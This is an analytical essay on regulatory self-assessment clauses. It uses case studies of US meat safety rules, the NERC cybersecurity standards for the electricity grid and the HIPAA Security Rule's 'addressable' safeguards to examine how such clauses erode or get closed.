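# What Happens When Regulated Parties Judge Which Safeguards Apply to Them

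## What a self-assessment clause hands over, and why regulators write one

A self-assessment clause is a provision in a law, standard or company policy that lets the regulated party judge whether, or how far, a safeguard applies to it. Such clauses are common in safety regulation. An electricity company may decide which of its control systems matter enough to need protection from hackers; a bank may use its own model to estimate the losses it must hold capital against; a developer of advanced AI may decide whether its newest model is dangerous enough to call for tighter security. In each case, the rules already require a safeguard above some level of size, risk or capability, but the party that would have to pay for the safeguard decides whether a particular case is above that level.

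A self-assessment clause lets a firm with a financial stake in the answer judge which safeguards apply to it. The firm may get the answer wrong, deliberately or not, and if it does so a little more each year, the safeguards end up protecting very little. Regulators know this but have decent reasons for writing such clauses anyway, as they do for food plants, chemical works and stockbrokers, among others. Only evidence can show whether the protection does erode, and the answer may well depend on how a given clause works.

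### The parts of a clause

The American meat and poultry rules of 1996 make a convenient specimen. They rest on a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, which Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe in some detail. A processing firm must list the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where it can control them, and fix a limit for each point. The five parts of a self-assessment clause are all there:

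- The threshold, meaning the level at which a safeguard becomes due. In a meat plant this is the limit at a control point (a cooking temperature, say). If the process strays past the limit, the firm must correct it and keep the affected meat off the market. The firm picks the figure.
- Who judges. The firm again, since it also monitors whether the process has strayed.
- By what standard. The limit must eliminate the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Official guides give examples, but they bind nobody.
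- What record the firm keeps. A recorded decision that a threshold has or has not been met is a *determination*, and the meat rules demand a great many records.
- Who can overrule. The firm needs no approval before it starts. Department of Agriculture inspectors can read the plan and the records, take their own samples, and later find the plan inadequate.

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act combines the parts differently. It requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how they might use less. The standard is "a good faith and reasonable effort". A state-authorised planner, acting as third-party assessor, must certify each plan, but the public never sees it and the firm need not carry it out.

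The power to overrule deserves the most suspicion, because a regulator can hold it without the expertise or staff to use it. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by Congress's audit office, which found that the inspectors stationed in meat plants typically lacked the expertise to evaluate a hazard plan. New Zealand had only two mining inspectors when an explosion killed twenty-nine people in the Pike River mine in 2010, as Black (2014) notes in *Learning from Regulatory Disasters*.

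### Four different judgements

Clauses also differ in what they leave the firm to decide. The most basic decision is scope, meaning whether the rule covers a given plant, product or piece of equipment. Many regulators make that decision themselves. For example, the 1992 chemical accident rule of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies to firms that hold more than a stated quantity of a listed chemical. This is a bright-line criterion, a test that outsiders can apply with little judgement. When a firm decides scope for itself, a wrong answer is unusually hard to find, because a firm that has put itself outside the rule writes no plan, keeps no records under it and gives inspectors no reason to visit.

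A firm covered by the rule may still have to judge which safeguards are reasonable. *Regulation as Delegation* (Bamberger, 2006) gives the example of the Federal Trade Commission's 2003 data security standard, which told financial firms to build a programme "appropriate to your size and complexity". An inspector can at least look at the programme, but one who finds it weak will have to argue about what "appropriate" requires.

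A self-assessment clause can also let a firm judge the size of its own risk. New Jersey relied on chemical plants to assess how vulnerable they were to terrorist attack, and bank capital rules have let banks estimate their own likely losses. To check such an estimate, an outsider needs the firm's data and method, and some idea of what other methods would have shown.

Finally, a firm may judge whether it complies. OSHA's chemical rule, for example, requires firms to certify their operating procedures every year. This hands over the least discretion if the requirement is definite, because someone else can check the same facts against the same text. If the requirement is only to be reasonable, the firm has to judge again what is reasonable before it can certify that it complies.

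A regulator can keep some of these judgements and leave others to the firm within a single rule. Under OSHA's rule, a fixed list determines what is covered, while the firm analyses its own hazards and chooses its own precautions. Bamberger compares the arrangement to Congress passing a vague statute and leaving an agency to fill in the details. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows a difference in accountability. An agency must show others its reasoning, and its decisions are open to review, whereas a firm filling in the details of a safety rule usually doesn't have to justify its choices or have them reviewed.

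### The case for letting the firm decide

Lawyers have long described part of this choice as one between rules and standards. A rule, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour, fixes its content in advance. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves someone to decide after the event what it prohibits. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice largely as a matter of cost. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to use, because each person has to work out what the standard demands before acting and a court has to work it out again afterwards. When people can cheaply find out what a rule means for them, they are more likely to follow it than to follow a standard whose content is decided only after they act.

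A rule works well when thousands of people do much the same thing, because the regulator only has to write it once. When every site is different, the regulator would need to write a new rule for each, so a standard may be more practical. A self-assessment clause is a standard that lets the regulated party make the first determination of what it must do. If nobody reviews that determination, it is also final, whereas under an ordinary standard a court or an agency makes the final decision.

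Management-based regulation takes this furthest. The government tells firms to study their own hazards and write their own safety plans, and sometimes to follow those plans, but it doesn't tell them which equipment to install or what result to reach. Coglianese and Lazer explain when this makes sense. If the government can measure the result it cares about at a tolerable cost, it can set a target. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe equipment. Management-based regulation is suited to cases where neither condition holds, because that is when firms have the largest advantage in knowledge over the government.

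That description fits many dangerous industries. The National Academy of Sciences' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* says catastrophic risks can arise from interactions among conditions peculiar to one site, which a regulator will not know about and even the operator may struggle to foresee. Measuring outcomes is little help when the outcome to prevent is an explosion that happens once in decades. A rule that names specific equipment can also tie an industry to the technology available when the rule was written. A weaker argument is that managers tend to find rules they wrote themselves reasonable and may follow them more willingly.

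Critics of self-assessment can forget that bright-line rules also fail. Bamberger mentions a neonatal clinic that had to do extra paperwork whenever a newborn died before day thirty. Staff focused on keeping babies alive until then, and long-term survival did not change.

Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors can enforce vague planning criteria only arbitrarily, and that some will come to read the ambiguities in the firm's favour. They also warn that very specific criteria remove the flexibility that justified the approach. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, wanted such strategies to get more consideration but thought their results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough to protect the environment on their own.

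### Two ways for the protection to wear away

The simplest account of what goes wrong is about penalties. Let $C$ be the cost of the safeguard, $p$ the chance that the regulator catches a false determination, and $F$ the penalty if it does. A firm that cares only about money declares itself below the threshold whenever

$$C > p \times F.$$

Suppose the safeguard costs $1 million, the regulator catches one false determination in ten, and the penalty is $5 million. The expected penalty is $500,000, so the firm comes out $500,000 ahead by misreporting. To remove that gain, the regulator would have to double either the penalty or the rate of detection. The firm's true risk affects this calculation only insofar as blatant misreporting is easier to catch.

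Coglianese and Lazer work out a fuller version in which the firm first decides whether to study its hazards and then whether to act on what it finds. In this version, the prospect of being forced to act can deter a firm from doing the study. For example, a study with a 10% chance of revealing a $1 million saving is worth $100,000 to the firm, which will go ahead if the study costs less than that. But if there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem whose solution benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to fix it for $2 million, the expected value drops to minus $100,000 and the firm won't do the study. It then doesn't have to lie about being above a threshold, because it has deliberately avoided finding out.

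The penalty account does not imply that every firm misreports, because safety sometimes pays for itself, which aligns the firm's interest with the public's. In Massachusetts, where facilities did not have to carry out their toxics plans, about 80% of those in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That figure is self-reported and could include facilities that carried out only a few projects. Even so, Coglianese and Lazer think that firms most often lack the incentive both to plan properly and to act.

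Bamberger's deeper complaint is that firms often do not calculate in this way. The routines that make a company efficient also filter out news of unfamiliar dangers, so well-meaning people can misjudge a risk unintentionally. A bigger fine does little to correct an error that nobody at the firm has noticed. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel-winning economists among its leaders, badly underestimated risks to its own money. In a survey of corporate directors after the collapse of the energy company Enron, 45.9% said their organisation had no formal process for identifying risk, and another 17% were not sure.

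A firm can also reach the wrong answer without lying or failing to see its own risk. Most risks worth regulating can be estimated in several defensible ways, using different baseline years, data or statistical models, and a firm may be free to choose among them. Suppose a firm's true risk is 100 on some scale and the threshold is 90. It has five methods, each right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10. The firm runs all five and reports the lowest result.

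| Methods tried | Average of the lowest result | Chance that at least one falls below 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16% |
| 2 | 94 | 29% |
| 5 | 88 | 58% |
| 10 | 85 | 82% |

With five methods, the lowest result averages about 88, so more often than not a firm that belongs above the threshold of 90 can report itself below it, and every calculation in its file will be correct. Raising the penalty doesn't help here, because an inspector who reruns the chosen method will get the same number. If the firm had no choice and had to report the average of the five results, it would fall below 90 only about 1% of the time.

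The example favors the firm in two ways. First, it treats the methods' errors as independent. Real methods share data and assumptions, so their errors tend to move together, and a firm gains less by trying several. If the correlation between errors were one half, the lowest of five estimates would average about 92, still above the threshold of 90. Second, the example gives the firm a true risk near the threshold. A firm with a true risk of 120 would have less than a 1% chance of finding a method that put it below 90. Choice of method should therefore chiefly affect marginal cases, whereas a firm that expects no inspection may misreport a risk of any size.

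### Erosion, loosening and closure

Erosion is a fall *over time* in the protection a clause gives, so a single bad determination is not erosion. But both accounts can easily be extended to explain change over time. Firms that start out cautious learn how rarely inspectors come, and revise $p$ downwards. Consultants carry the most favourable method from one client to the next, and a firm that used to try one method now tries five. A company that pays for a safeguard notices that its competitors do not.

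All of these are examples of erosion in practice, where the text stays the same but its users increasingly read it in their own favour. Detecting erosion requires data on determinations over several years, and even that can be misleading. If fewer firms report themselves above a threshold, some may have reduced their risk, as the regulator hoped.

Erosion can also come from changes to the text, when whoever controls it raises the threshold, widens an exemption or removes a duty to keep records. These changes are far easier to see, since anyone can compare two versions, but harder to interpret. A regulator may loosen a clause because the industry lobbied for it, or because the old threshold caught thousands of harmless cases, and much protection is likely to be lost only in the first situation. Each form of erosion can also lead to the other, as when an amendment makes official a reading that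 firms had adopted years before.

Closure is the opposite change, one that takes the judgement away from the regulated party or limits it. A regulator might replace the firm's judgement with a bright-line criterion, bring in a third-party assessor, or set a floor below which the firm's own estimate cannot lower the requirement. Closure suggests that somebody thought the clause was failing, but it does not establish that it was.

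### The clauses nobody hears about

Self-assessment clauses that failed are much better known than those that worked, which skews almost any collection of cases. Black studied five regulatory disasters, including the Pike River mine explosion, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the near-collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland. Black says these cases were chosen because they were uncontroversial examples of disaster and each had been through an independent inquiry that produced extensive factual material. This is a sensible way to study how regulation fails, but it cannot show how often it fails, because no one holds a public inquiry when there has been no disaster.

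An absence of incidents is also poor evidence that a clause works. Black points out that regulatory systems can carry "latent" failures, which come to light only when something goes badly wrong, so a clean record may reflect a sound clause or just luck. For rare catastrophes, statistics can seldom show which. The National Academy of Sciences found that claims about the merits of different types of regulation were too often anecdotal, and that there was a lack of systematic research on which type works where.

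Reforms are skewed in a similar way. Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese argue that critics and lawmakers typically blame regulation first after a national disaster, and that the reform that follows is not always needed, according to an essay in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*. Lawmakers may therefore remove a self-assessment clause that had little to do with the accident, and others may then cite its removal as further proof that self-assessment fails. A count of disasters is weaker evidence than a count of how many firms declared themselves below a threshold and how many of those an outsider with the same data would have placed above it.

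## Deciding which assets count: cybersecurity rules for the US electricity grid

The US electricity grid comes close to providing such a count. Since 2008, federal rules have required power companies to protect the grid's control computers from hackers. At first, each company decided which of its power stations, substations and control centres were important enough for the rules to cover. A survey soon showed that most companies had listed none, and the industry's reliability body eventually replaced their judgement with fixed criteria.

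### Who writes the rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry's reliability body, drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Under a 2005 law, approved standards are mandatory and either NERC or FERC can enforce them, though regional bodies do most of the auditing on NERC's behalf.

FERC has less power than this suggests. In *2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter*, Wellinghoff (2009), its chairman, told a member of Congress that a standard needs a two-thirds vote from industry stakeholders before it can reach FERC, a process that typically takes years. FERC can then send a bad standard back, or approve it and order improvements, but it cannot rewrite the text. Wellinghoff thought drafters could weaken standards beforehand to win the vote, because they know that a well-written standard is of little value if the industry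 rejects it. Power companies therefore had a large say in the wording of the self-assessment clause as well as in its use.

### One list decided the rest

FERC approved the first eight mandatory standards in January 2008, in Order 706, published as FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008). The standards go by the initials CIP. The first of them, CIP-002, set out three steps:

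- The company devised its own "risk-based assessment methodology".
- It applied that method every year to list its critical assets, meaning facilities whose loss or degradation would affect the reliability of the grid.
- From that list it drew up a second one, of the computers and networks essential to running those assets.

The other seven standards covered staff background checks, electronic and physical barriers, incident reports, recovery plans and similar matters. Nearly all their duties applied to the equipment on the second list. FERC called CIP-002 the cornerstone of the set because it determined which equipment those duties covered. CIP-002 required companies to consider certain types of facility, including control centres and substations, but a company could consider every substation it owned and list none.

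A company's choice of method could determine in advance which assets counted as critical. Engineers design the grid to survive the loss of any single large component, a principle known as "N minus 1". U.S. Power, a generating company that was openly asking for guidance, pointed out that New England had so much spare capacity that any generator there could logically assume none of its plants was critical. By the same reasoning, no plant or substation anywhere would need protection, which FERC called a "nonsensical result". N minus 1 is a respectable engineering rule, but nobody designed it for cyberattacks. A hacker can strike several sites at once, and can disable one for long enough that others fail before it returns to service.

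FERC saw the weakness and ordered NERC to fix it. NERC was to give companies guidance on their methods, make a senior manager approve each method, and set up an outside review of every list. The reviewer could add assets but not remove them, and its decision would prevail in any dispute, subject to a possible appeal. NERC and many companies objected that ordinary audits would be enough. FERC replied that audits would take years to reach every company, and gaps could go unnoticed in the meantime. It did concede that companies would not have to record why they had left a particular asset off the list.

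### Three phrases that let companies out

Three phrases in the standards allowed even a company that listed its assets honestly to do less than the standards otherwise required. Order 706 dealt with each phrase differently.

All eight standards directed companies to interpret and apply them using "reasonable business judgment." NERC's accompanying guide linked the phrase to corporate law, where courts leave directors' decisions alone except in extreme circumstances. FERC thought this was the wrong test. The corporate rule protects directors acting for their own shareholders, but an attack on one power company can affect the whole grid.

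NERC agreed to drop the phrase, and the association of rural electric cooperatives conceded that it would let companies more or less exempt themselves. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, said the drafters had meant to let companies choose how to comply, not whether to comply. Tampa Electric feared that without the phrase it would have to buy very expensive controls that added no security. FERC answered that the standards were already so general that companies had to make choices, that companies could still legitimately consider cost, and that Tampa Electric had not explained how the problem would arise. It ordered NERC to remove the phrase before audits began.

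Some requirements let a company skip a measure if it documented either a substitute or "an acceptance of risk". The standards gave no guidance on when accepting the risk was appropriate. Entergy, a large utility, defended the practice as long established among senior managers. Others noted that no company can eliminate all risk, which FERC accepted as probably true but irrelevant. On a shared grid, a manager who accepts a risk also accepts it for neighbouring companies, so someone who can see the whole system should decide whether it is tolerable. FERC ordered this phrase removed as well.

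The best objection came from associations of publicly owned utilities, which argued that a badly tested software patch can crash a control system, so installing it may be more dangerous than leaving a known flaw alone. FERC agreed and allowed for such cases under the third phrase. Another commenter warned that companies would keep accepting risks without disclosing them. That seems right, if incomplete, and it is why the reporting rules attached to the third phrase matter.

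**"Technical feasibility."** This one survived. Much of the equipment in power plants and substations was built to run for decades, before anyone worried about hackers, and some of it cannot run antivirus software or accept updates. NERC's original guide treated feasibility as a simple can-or-cannot question about equipment the company already owned, and said no company had to replace anything to comply. FERC kept the exception but widened its meaning to cover what is safe and operationally reasonable. In return, a company using it would have to:

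- put in place other measures that give comparable security;
- plan how to stop needing the exception, with a timetable or an explanation of why no date was possible;
- get a senior manager's approval;
- notify the regional body, whose auditors would then approve or reject the exception.

FERC originally wanted regulators to approve each exception up front. Companies replied that NERC and the regional bodies lacked the expertise, that waiting for approval would cause delays, and that a central file of the grid's weak points would be a security risk. FERC moved the approval into on-site audits and told auditors to prioritize the companies claiming the most exceptions. It also required NERC to report every year on how often companies used exceptions.

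A company's judgment under the surviving phrase is easier to check than its judgment under the other two. An auditor who knows the equipment can check whether a twenty-year-old controller will accept a password, but nobody can check in the same way whether a manager was right to find a risk acceptable.

### The Assante letter

None of this helped with an asset that a company had never listed. *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), a letter to the industry from NERC's chief security officer dated 7 April 2009, discussed a survey in which companies had certified their own compliance with CIP-002 for the second half of 2008. Only 31% of the companies that responded had identified at least one critical asset, and only 23% had identified a critical computer system. The share listing at least one critical asset was 29% among owners and operators of generation and just under 63%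 among owners of transmission lines and substations.

NERC partly expected the low totals, since most of the companies on its register are small and own nothing of high priority. The transmission figure is harder to explain this way. More than a third of the companies that own the high-voltage network reported having no facility whose loss or degradation would affect its reliability. Assante also singled out two groups of companies in the rules' phase-in plan. Across those groups, 73% of companies had listed nothing, and Assante said NERC would investigate whether that was possible.

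Assante's explanation was mostly about habits of thought. Engineers were used to random failures, which strike one component at a time and can be studied statistically. An intelligent attacker could take over every device in one or several substations, and could misuse equipment as well as switch it off. Companies seemed to have started by assuming that nothing was critical and then added assets one by one. Assante suggested that they instead treat every asset as critical until they could rule it out.

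The survey's headline figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Wellinghoff pointed out that the survey counted a tiny company the same as one with dozens of generating units, so nobody could tell how much of the country's generating capacity the 29% represented. Audits had also not begun, so no outsider had yet compared the lists with the equipment.

Later evidence was better because it came from a reviewer outside the companies. NERC examined the methods of many companies of different sizes and concluded that they "generally do not adequately identify all Critical Assets", according to FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011), a proposal to approve new criteria. NERC also found that the 2009 results varied by region in ways that suggested companies were applying the standard inconsistently.

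The clause therefore worked badly, but it is hard to call this erosion, because the lists were short from the beginning. The motive is also uncertain. Listing nothing saved a company a great deal of money, but a company applying N minus 1 in good faith might equally have listed nothing.

### Seventeen criteria

NERC's answer was version 4 of the standards, which FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012), also known as Order 761, approved. Companies would no longer devise a method. They would go through a checklist of 17 bright-line criteria, which covered, among other things, power plants of 1,500 megawatts or more at one site, transmission facilities operating at 500 kilovolts or more, and every generator that a grid operator's plan relied on to restart the system after a blackout. NERC's industry surveys give an idea of what would change, as FERC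 reported:

| Facilities classed as critical | Under companies' own methods | Under version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Substations at 500 kilovolts and above | 270 | 437 |
| Substations at 300 kilovolts and above | 50% | 70% |
| Control centres | 425 | 553 |

On these figures, companies had left out 167 of the 437 largest substations, or 38%. Some of those omissions may have been sensible. NV Energy, a Nevada utility, complained that the 500-kilovolt criterion would cover lines at the edge of its network that the wider grid did not need. Hydro-Québec said that voltage and megawatts were poor measures of importance, and wanted companies' own assessments to continue alongside the criteria. FERC rejected both objections, saying that NERC had given an adequate technical basis for its numbers and that clarity and consistency were valuable, but it did not claim that each of the 437 substations was indispensable.

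The criteria also omitted 201 control centres, about a quarter of the total, even though FERC had said in 2008 that it could hardly imagine a major control centre that wasn't critical. One regional auditing body warned that hackers might use a small control centre outside the criteria to reach a larger one on the same network. The criteria would also drop some assets, mostly smaller generators, that companies had listed under their own methods.

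Version 4 took away the regulator's judgement about which assets had to be protected, along with the company's. In 2008 FERC had wanted an outside reviewer who could correct a company's list by adding assets to it. Under version 4, companies could protect more than the criteria required, but neither NERC nor FERC could compel them to protect an asset that did not meet the criteria. Utilities and their trade associations argued for this, saying that giving auditors discretion would undo the certainty that the criteria provided, and FERC agreed.

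### A plant near the line

Suppose a company owns a power plant with three units of 505 megawatts each, or 1,515 in total. Under the old rules, it could have argued that the region had enough reserves to cope without the plant, and an auditor who disagreed would have had to challenge its whole method. Under version 4, the plant is critical because its capacity exceeds 1,500 megawatts. An outsider can check this using the federal government's data on generator capacity. NERC used that data to estimate that the criterion would cover about 146 generators, with 29% of the country's installed capacity. It based the 1,500-megawatt threshold on the largest reserves that grid operators keep to replace sudden losses.

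The owner can still get the plant off the list, perhaps by making it slightly smaller. The criterion uses the plant's highest rated capability over the previous twelve months, so if the owner lowers the rating by 16 megawatts, to 1,499, the plant drops off the list a year later. If each megawatt-hour earns a profit of $10, those 16 megawatts are worth at most about $1.4 million a year. An owner who expects to spend more than that on security has a reason to give them up, and can do so without lying. A hacker who took control of the plant could still do almost exactly as much damage as before.

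Rearranging the computers may be a cheaper way to avoid the rules. For a plant on the list, FERC explained, a company had to consider only shared systems that could disrupt 1,500 megawatts or more within 15 minutes. A control network that runs all three units counts, but if the owner moves one unit to a separate network, the shared network controls only 1,010 megawatts and neither network counts. The plant is still a critical asset, but the rules no longer cover the computers that run its generators. A system that manages the coal supply would not count either, even if it served the whole plant, because the generators could run for more than 15 minutes without it.

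The rearrangement does improve security, because a hacker who breaks into one network can now shut down two units at most. But if the two networks use the same software and passwords, a hacker who gets into one can probably get into the other, and these rules don't require the plant's owner to prevent that.

FERC also warned that a published threshold may show attackers which kinds of facility have no mandatory protection. Two plants of 1,499 megawatts would together be a bigger target than the one in the example, though a control centre running both would qualify as critical. The grid operator MISO worried that owners might shut down some units that the grid cannot do without, to avoid the cost of having them listed. FERC thought it could deal with that by letting owners recover the cost through their rates.

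### Low, medium and high

Version 4 never took effect. NERC had always described it as an interim step, and in November 2013 FERC approved its replacement, version 5, in Order 791 and let companies move to it directly from version 3. As a result, companies kept drawing up their own lists under version 3 until version 5 took over in 2016, more than eight years after FERC had first ordered an outside check on those lists.

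The new version, described in FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013), sorts computer systems by the harm their loss or misuse could do to the grid. Large control centres are high-impact. Other control centres are medium-impact, as are power plants and transmission facilities much like those on the version 4 checklist. Every other system that can affect the grid within 15 minutes is low-impact. The plant in the example would still gain by staying under 1,500 megawatts, because it would be low-impact instead of medium-impact. But it would keep some duties, whereas under version 4 it would have had none.

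That gives companies less reason to keep a system below the line, provided the low tier requires something. At first it required very little. FERC found that version 5 set no specific controls for low-impact systems and no objective criteria for judging the controls a company chose. A company could no longer decide that a system was outside the rules, but it could decide how much protection the system got. FERC ordered NERC to fix this, but let it choose between specific controls and another approach. FERC also asked for a survey of how many assets the 15-minute test excluded entirely.

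Order 791 also dealt with a phrase in 17 requirements, where NERC had told companies to carry out their duties in a way that would "identify, assess, and correct" deficiencies. NERC wanted to move away from a "zero tolerance" system in which every small lapse was a violation, and to reward companies that found and repaired their own mistakes. FERC supported the aim but thought the wording too vague to enforce, because it gave auditors no way to tell a good internal control programme from a bad one. FERC told NERC to remove the phrase or propose something clearer within a year, and NERC removed it.

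This was a subtler kind of discretion than "acceptance of risk". A company would still have had to comply, but a failure might not have counted as a violation if the company could say it was correcting the problem.

### Where the rules stood in 2026

NERC has since added many of the protections the low tier lacked. A recent revision, CIP-003-11, covers low-impact systems that people can reach from outside over a network. Companies must verify the identity of remote users, protect passwords and similar information in transit, and detect malicious communications. The revision responds to the worry that a hacker could do as much damage by attacking many small sites together as by attacking one large one. Assante made a similar argument in 2009. The revision makes the exact line between low and medium less important.

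FERC's Order 919 may move slightly in the other direction. It concerns virtualization, which lets one physical machine run several simulated computers. The older standards were awkward to apply to such systems because they assumed that each device was a separate box. When NERC rewrote the standards, it also replaced "where technically feasible" with "per system capability" in some requirements.

The new phrase returns some discretion to companies, though much less than they had in 2008. A company can determine what its equipment is able to do, which an auditor can check against the equipment, but it cannot decide whether its plant matters or whether a risk is acceptable. However, the old phrase came with a procedure for reporting each exception and having it approved. If companies only have to keep their reasons on file until an auditor asks, regulators will find it harder to see whether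 the number of exceptions is growing.

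## Deciding which safeguards are reasonable, and grading oneself: health data and defence contractors

In 2008 FERC told the power industry to remove the phrase "reasonable business judgment" from its security standards. The federal security rule for electronic health records, which covers American hospitals, still contains a similar phrase. It lets an organisation skip certain safeguards, including encryption, if it decides that they are not "reasonable and appropriate" in its circumstances. Defence contractors cannot choose which of the Pentagon's fixed list of 110 security requirements apply to them, but for years the Pentagon has let them report for themselves how many they have met.

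### Safeguards an organisation can decline

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) instructed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to set security standards for health records. HHS issued them in 2003 as the Security Rule, which covers hospitals, doctors and insurers, and now also applies directly to the companies that handle data for them. The rule had to suit both a national insurer and a doctor with one receptionist. In its 2025 proposal to rewrite the rule, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*, HHS recalls that comments on the original draft overwhelmingly supported its view that organisations differed too much in size, equipment and risk for one set of solutions to suit them all. Many commenters also warned that specific technical requirements would soon be obsolete.

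HHS therefore split its detailed instructions into two kinds. Thirteen are "required", because HHS thought them so basic that nobody could protect records without them. The others are "addressable", which means that each organisation decides whether they suit it. Encryption is addressable, and the decision goes like this:

1. The organisation carries out a risk analysis, working out where it keeps patient data and what could happen to it. This step is itself a required safeguard.
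2. It asks whether encryption would be reasonable and appropriate, given its size and capabilities, the measures it already has, the cost, and how likely and how serious a breach would be.
3. If the answer is yes, it must encrypt.
4. If the answer is no, it must write down why, and put an equivalent measure in place if a reasonable one exists.
5. It reviews its security measures as circumstances change.

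Suppose a rural clinic has an old X-ray machine that cannot encrypt the images it stores, and three laptops that its doctors take on home visits. The clinic can make a good case for using the X-ray machine without encryption, because a new one would be expensive and the clinic can lock the room and disconnect the machine from the network. Leaving the laptops unencrypted is harder to justify, because they could be stolen from a parked car and most modern operating systems include encryption.

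In 2003 the clinic might have had a decent argument for leaving the laptops unencrypted too, because encryption cost more and slowed the machines down. The same clause should therefore produce a different answer today, even though HHS hasn't changed it. This is the main attraction of writing a rule this way, but it depends on the clinic reviewing its earlier decision. If somebody wrote "too expensive" in 2005 and never looked again, HHS is unlikely to find out, because the clinic keeps the record itself and HHS sees it only in an audit or an investigation.

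Step four also allows an organisation to use neither encryption nor a substitute if it judges them all unreasonable. In 2022 the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises HHS on HIPAA, recommended closing this gap. Organisations could still have declined a safeguard, but would have had to adopt a documented, reasonable alternative.

### "Addressable" read as "optional"

HHS has been telling organisations since at least 2004 that "addressable" does not mean "optional". Yet in its 2025 proposal it wrote that some organisations still act as if they need not comply with an addressable safeguard, or even with the broader standard behind it. HHS was also concerned that organisations had looked mainly at cost, which is only one of the factors they are supposed to weigh.

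This reversed the position HHS took in 2013, when a commenter asked it to drop the word because it was ambiguous. HHS refused, partly because it thought organisations understood their obligations well and partly to keep the rule flexible.

The evidence for the misreading is limited. HHS relies on its enforcement experience and its dealings with organisations, and doesn't say how many declined a safeguard or how good their reasons were. Nobody collects these determinations, so health care has no equivalent of the survey of power companies. The closest is a 2021 survey of health care cybersecurity professionals, in which only half of the respondents reported encrypting data in transit throughout their organisation. Some of the other half may have encrypted most of their traffic or documented a good reason for not doing so, but by 2021 there must have been few good reasons to send patient records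 unencrypted.

HHS has firmer figures on the required safeguards. In 2016 and 2017 it audited 166 health care organisations and insurers, along with 41 of the companies that handle data for them, on selected parts of the HIPAA rules:

| Audit finding | Health care organisations and insurers | Companies handling their data |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially met their duty to analyse risks | 14% | 17% |
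| Failed to manage risks adequately | 94% | 88% |

HHS cites these results in support of a stricter rule, but they can be used to argue for or against it. Risk analysis and risk management are both *required*, so nobody can blame these failures on the word "addressable". An organisation that neglects an explicit duty may well neglect encryption after HHS makes that compulsory too. On the other hand, risk analysis is the first step in deciding whether to decline a safeguard. If only 14% of organisations did it properly, most of the rest can have had little basis for calling encryption unreasonable. The advisory committee looked into the matter again between 2021 and 2023 and found little change.

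Organisations also had little reason to expect a visit from HHS. In 2023 it reached seven settlements over possible breaches of the Security Rule, in a country with thousands of hospitals and far more doctors' offices. The cases it investigated were serious. One organisation failed to notice an intruder for 20 months, until ransomware locked its files, and a large health system took two years to learn that it had been attacked.

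HHS also had trouble in court in 2021, when a federal appeals court ruled on encryption at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The rule calls for "a mechanism" to encrypt records, and the court held that it does not specify how effective the mechanism has to be. By the court's reasoning, a hospital could create a mechanism by having its employees sign an agreement to encrypt their portable devices. HHS disagrees, but under the ruling, even after accepting that encryption is reasonable for it, a hospital still has a good deal of room to decide what counts as encrypting.

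The number of large breaches has risen sharply, and HHS believes that fuller compliance would have prevented or limited many of those it investigated. This does not show that the addressable category caused the rise. Fewer than one in ten general hospitals had even a basic electronic record system in 2008, but nearly all had adopted a certified one by 2015. Criminals had far more data to steal, and ransomware had given them a new way to profit from it.

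### The case for keeping the choice

HHS proposed to abolish the distinction. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explained that organisations would then have to comply with all the rule's detailed specifications. The proposal goes further than the advisory committee's recommendation, which would have kept the right to use an alternative.

Cost is the most obvious objection. HHS estimated that the first year would cost about $9.3 billion, according to the National Law Review. Some of that money would buy safeguards that organisations arguably should have already, since an addressable safeguard is compulsory wherever it is reasonable. But some would be spent by organisations that had declined a safeguard for sound reasons. That share is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many such organisations there are.

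Small and rural providers would be affected most. HHS accepts that they struggle to hire security experts and have to choose between security and other pressing needs, and HIPAA requires it to take their needs and capabilities into account. HHS responds that criminals deliberately target small health care businesses, so the patients of a small clinic need protection just as much. That is true, but the clinic still has to find the money. If it closes, or puts off buying medical equipment to pay for network security, that may harm its patients more than a data breach would.

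Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), thought that HHS might be going too far in requiring encryption in almost all cases. For equipment like the X-ray machine in the example, a blanket requirement could force an expensive replacement for a small gain in security. This is a good argument for exceptions, but a weaker one for letting each organisation write its own. The grid regulators had a similar problem with old equipment, and they required companies to report each exception and submit it for approval.

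HHS denied that it was abandoning flexibility, because organisations would still choose how to meet each requirement. Several commenters had asked for a single set of clear standards. A hospital's security chief may welcome a clear rule because it helps in getting a budget from the board, while the board may prefer to keep its options open.

### Still waiting for a final rule

The proposal is not law. HHS published it on 6 January 2025, and two weeks later the incoming president ordered a freeze on pending regulations. The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*, from Fierce Healthcare. HHS missed its May 2026 target for a final rule, and the next edition of the government's regulatory agenda moved the date to July 2027.

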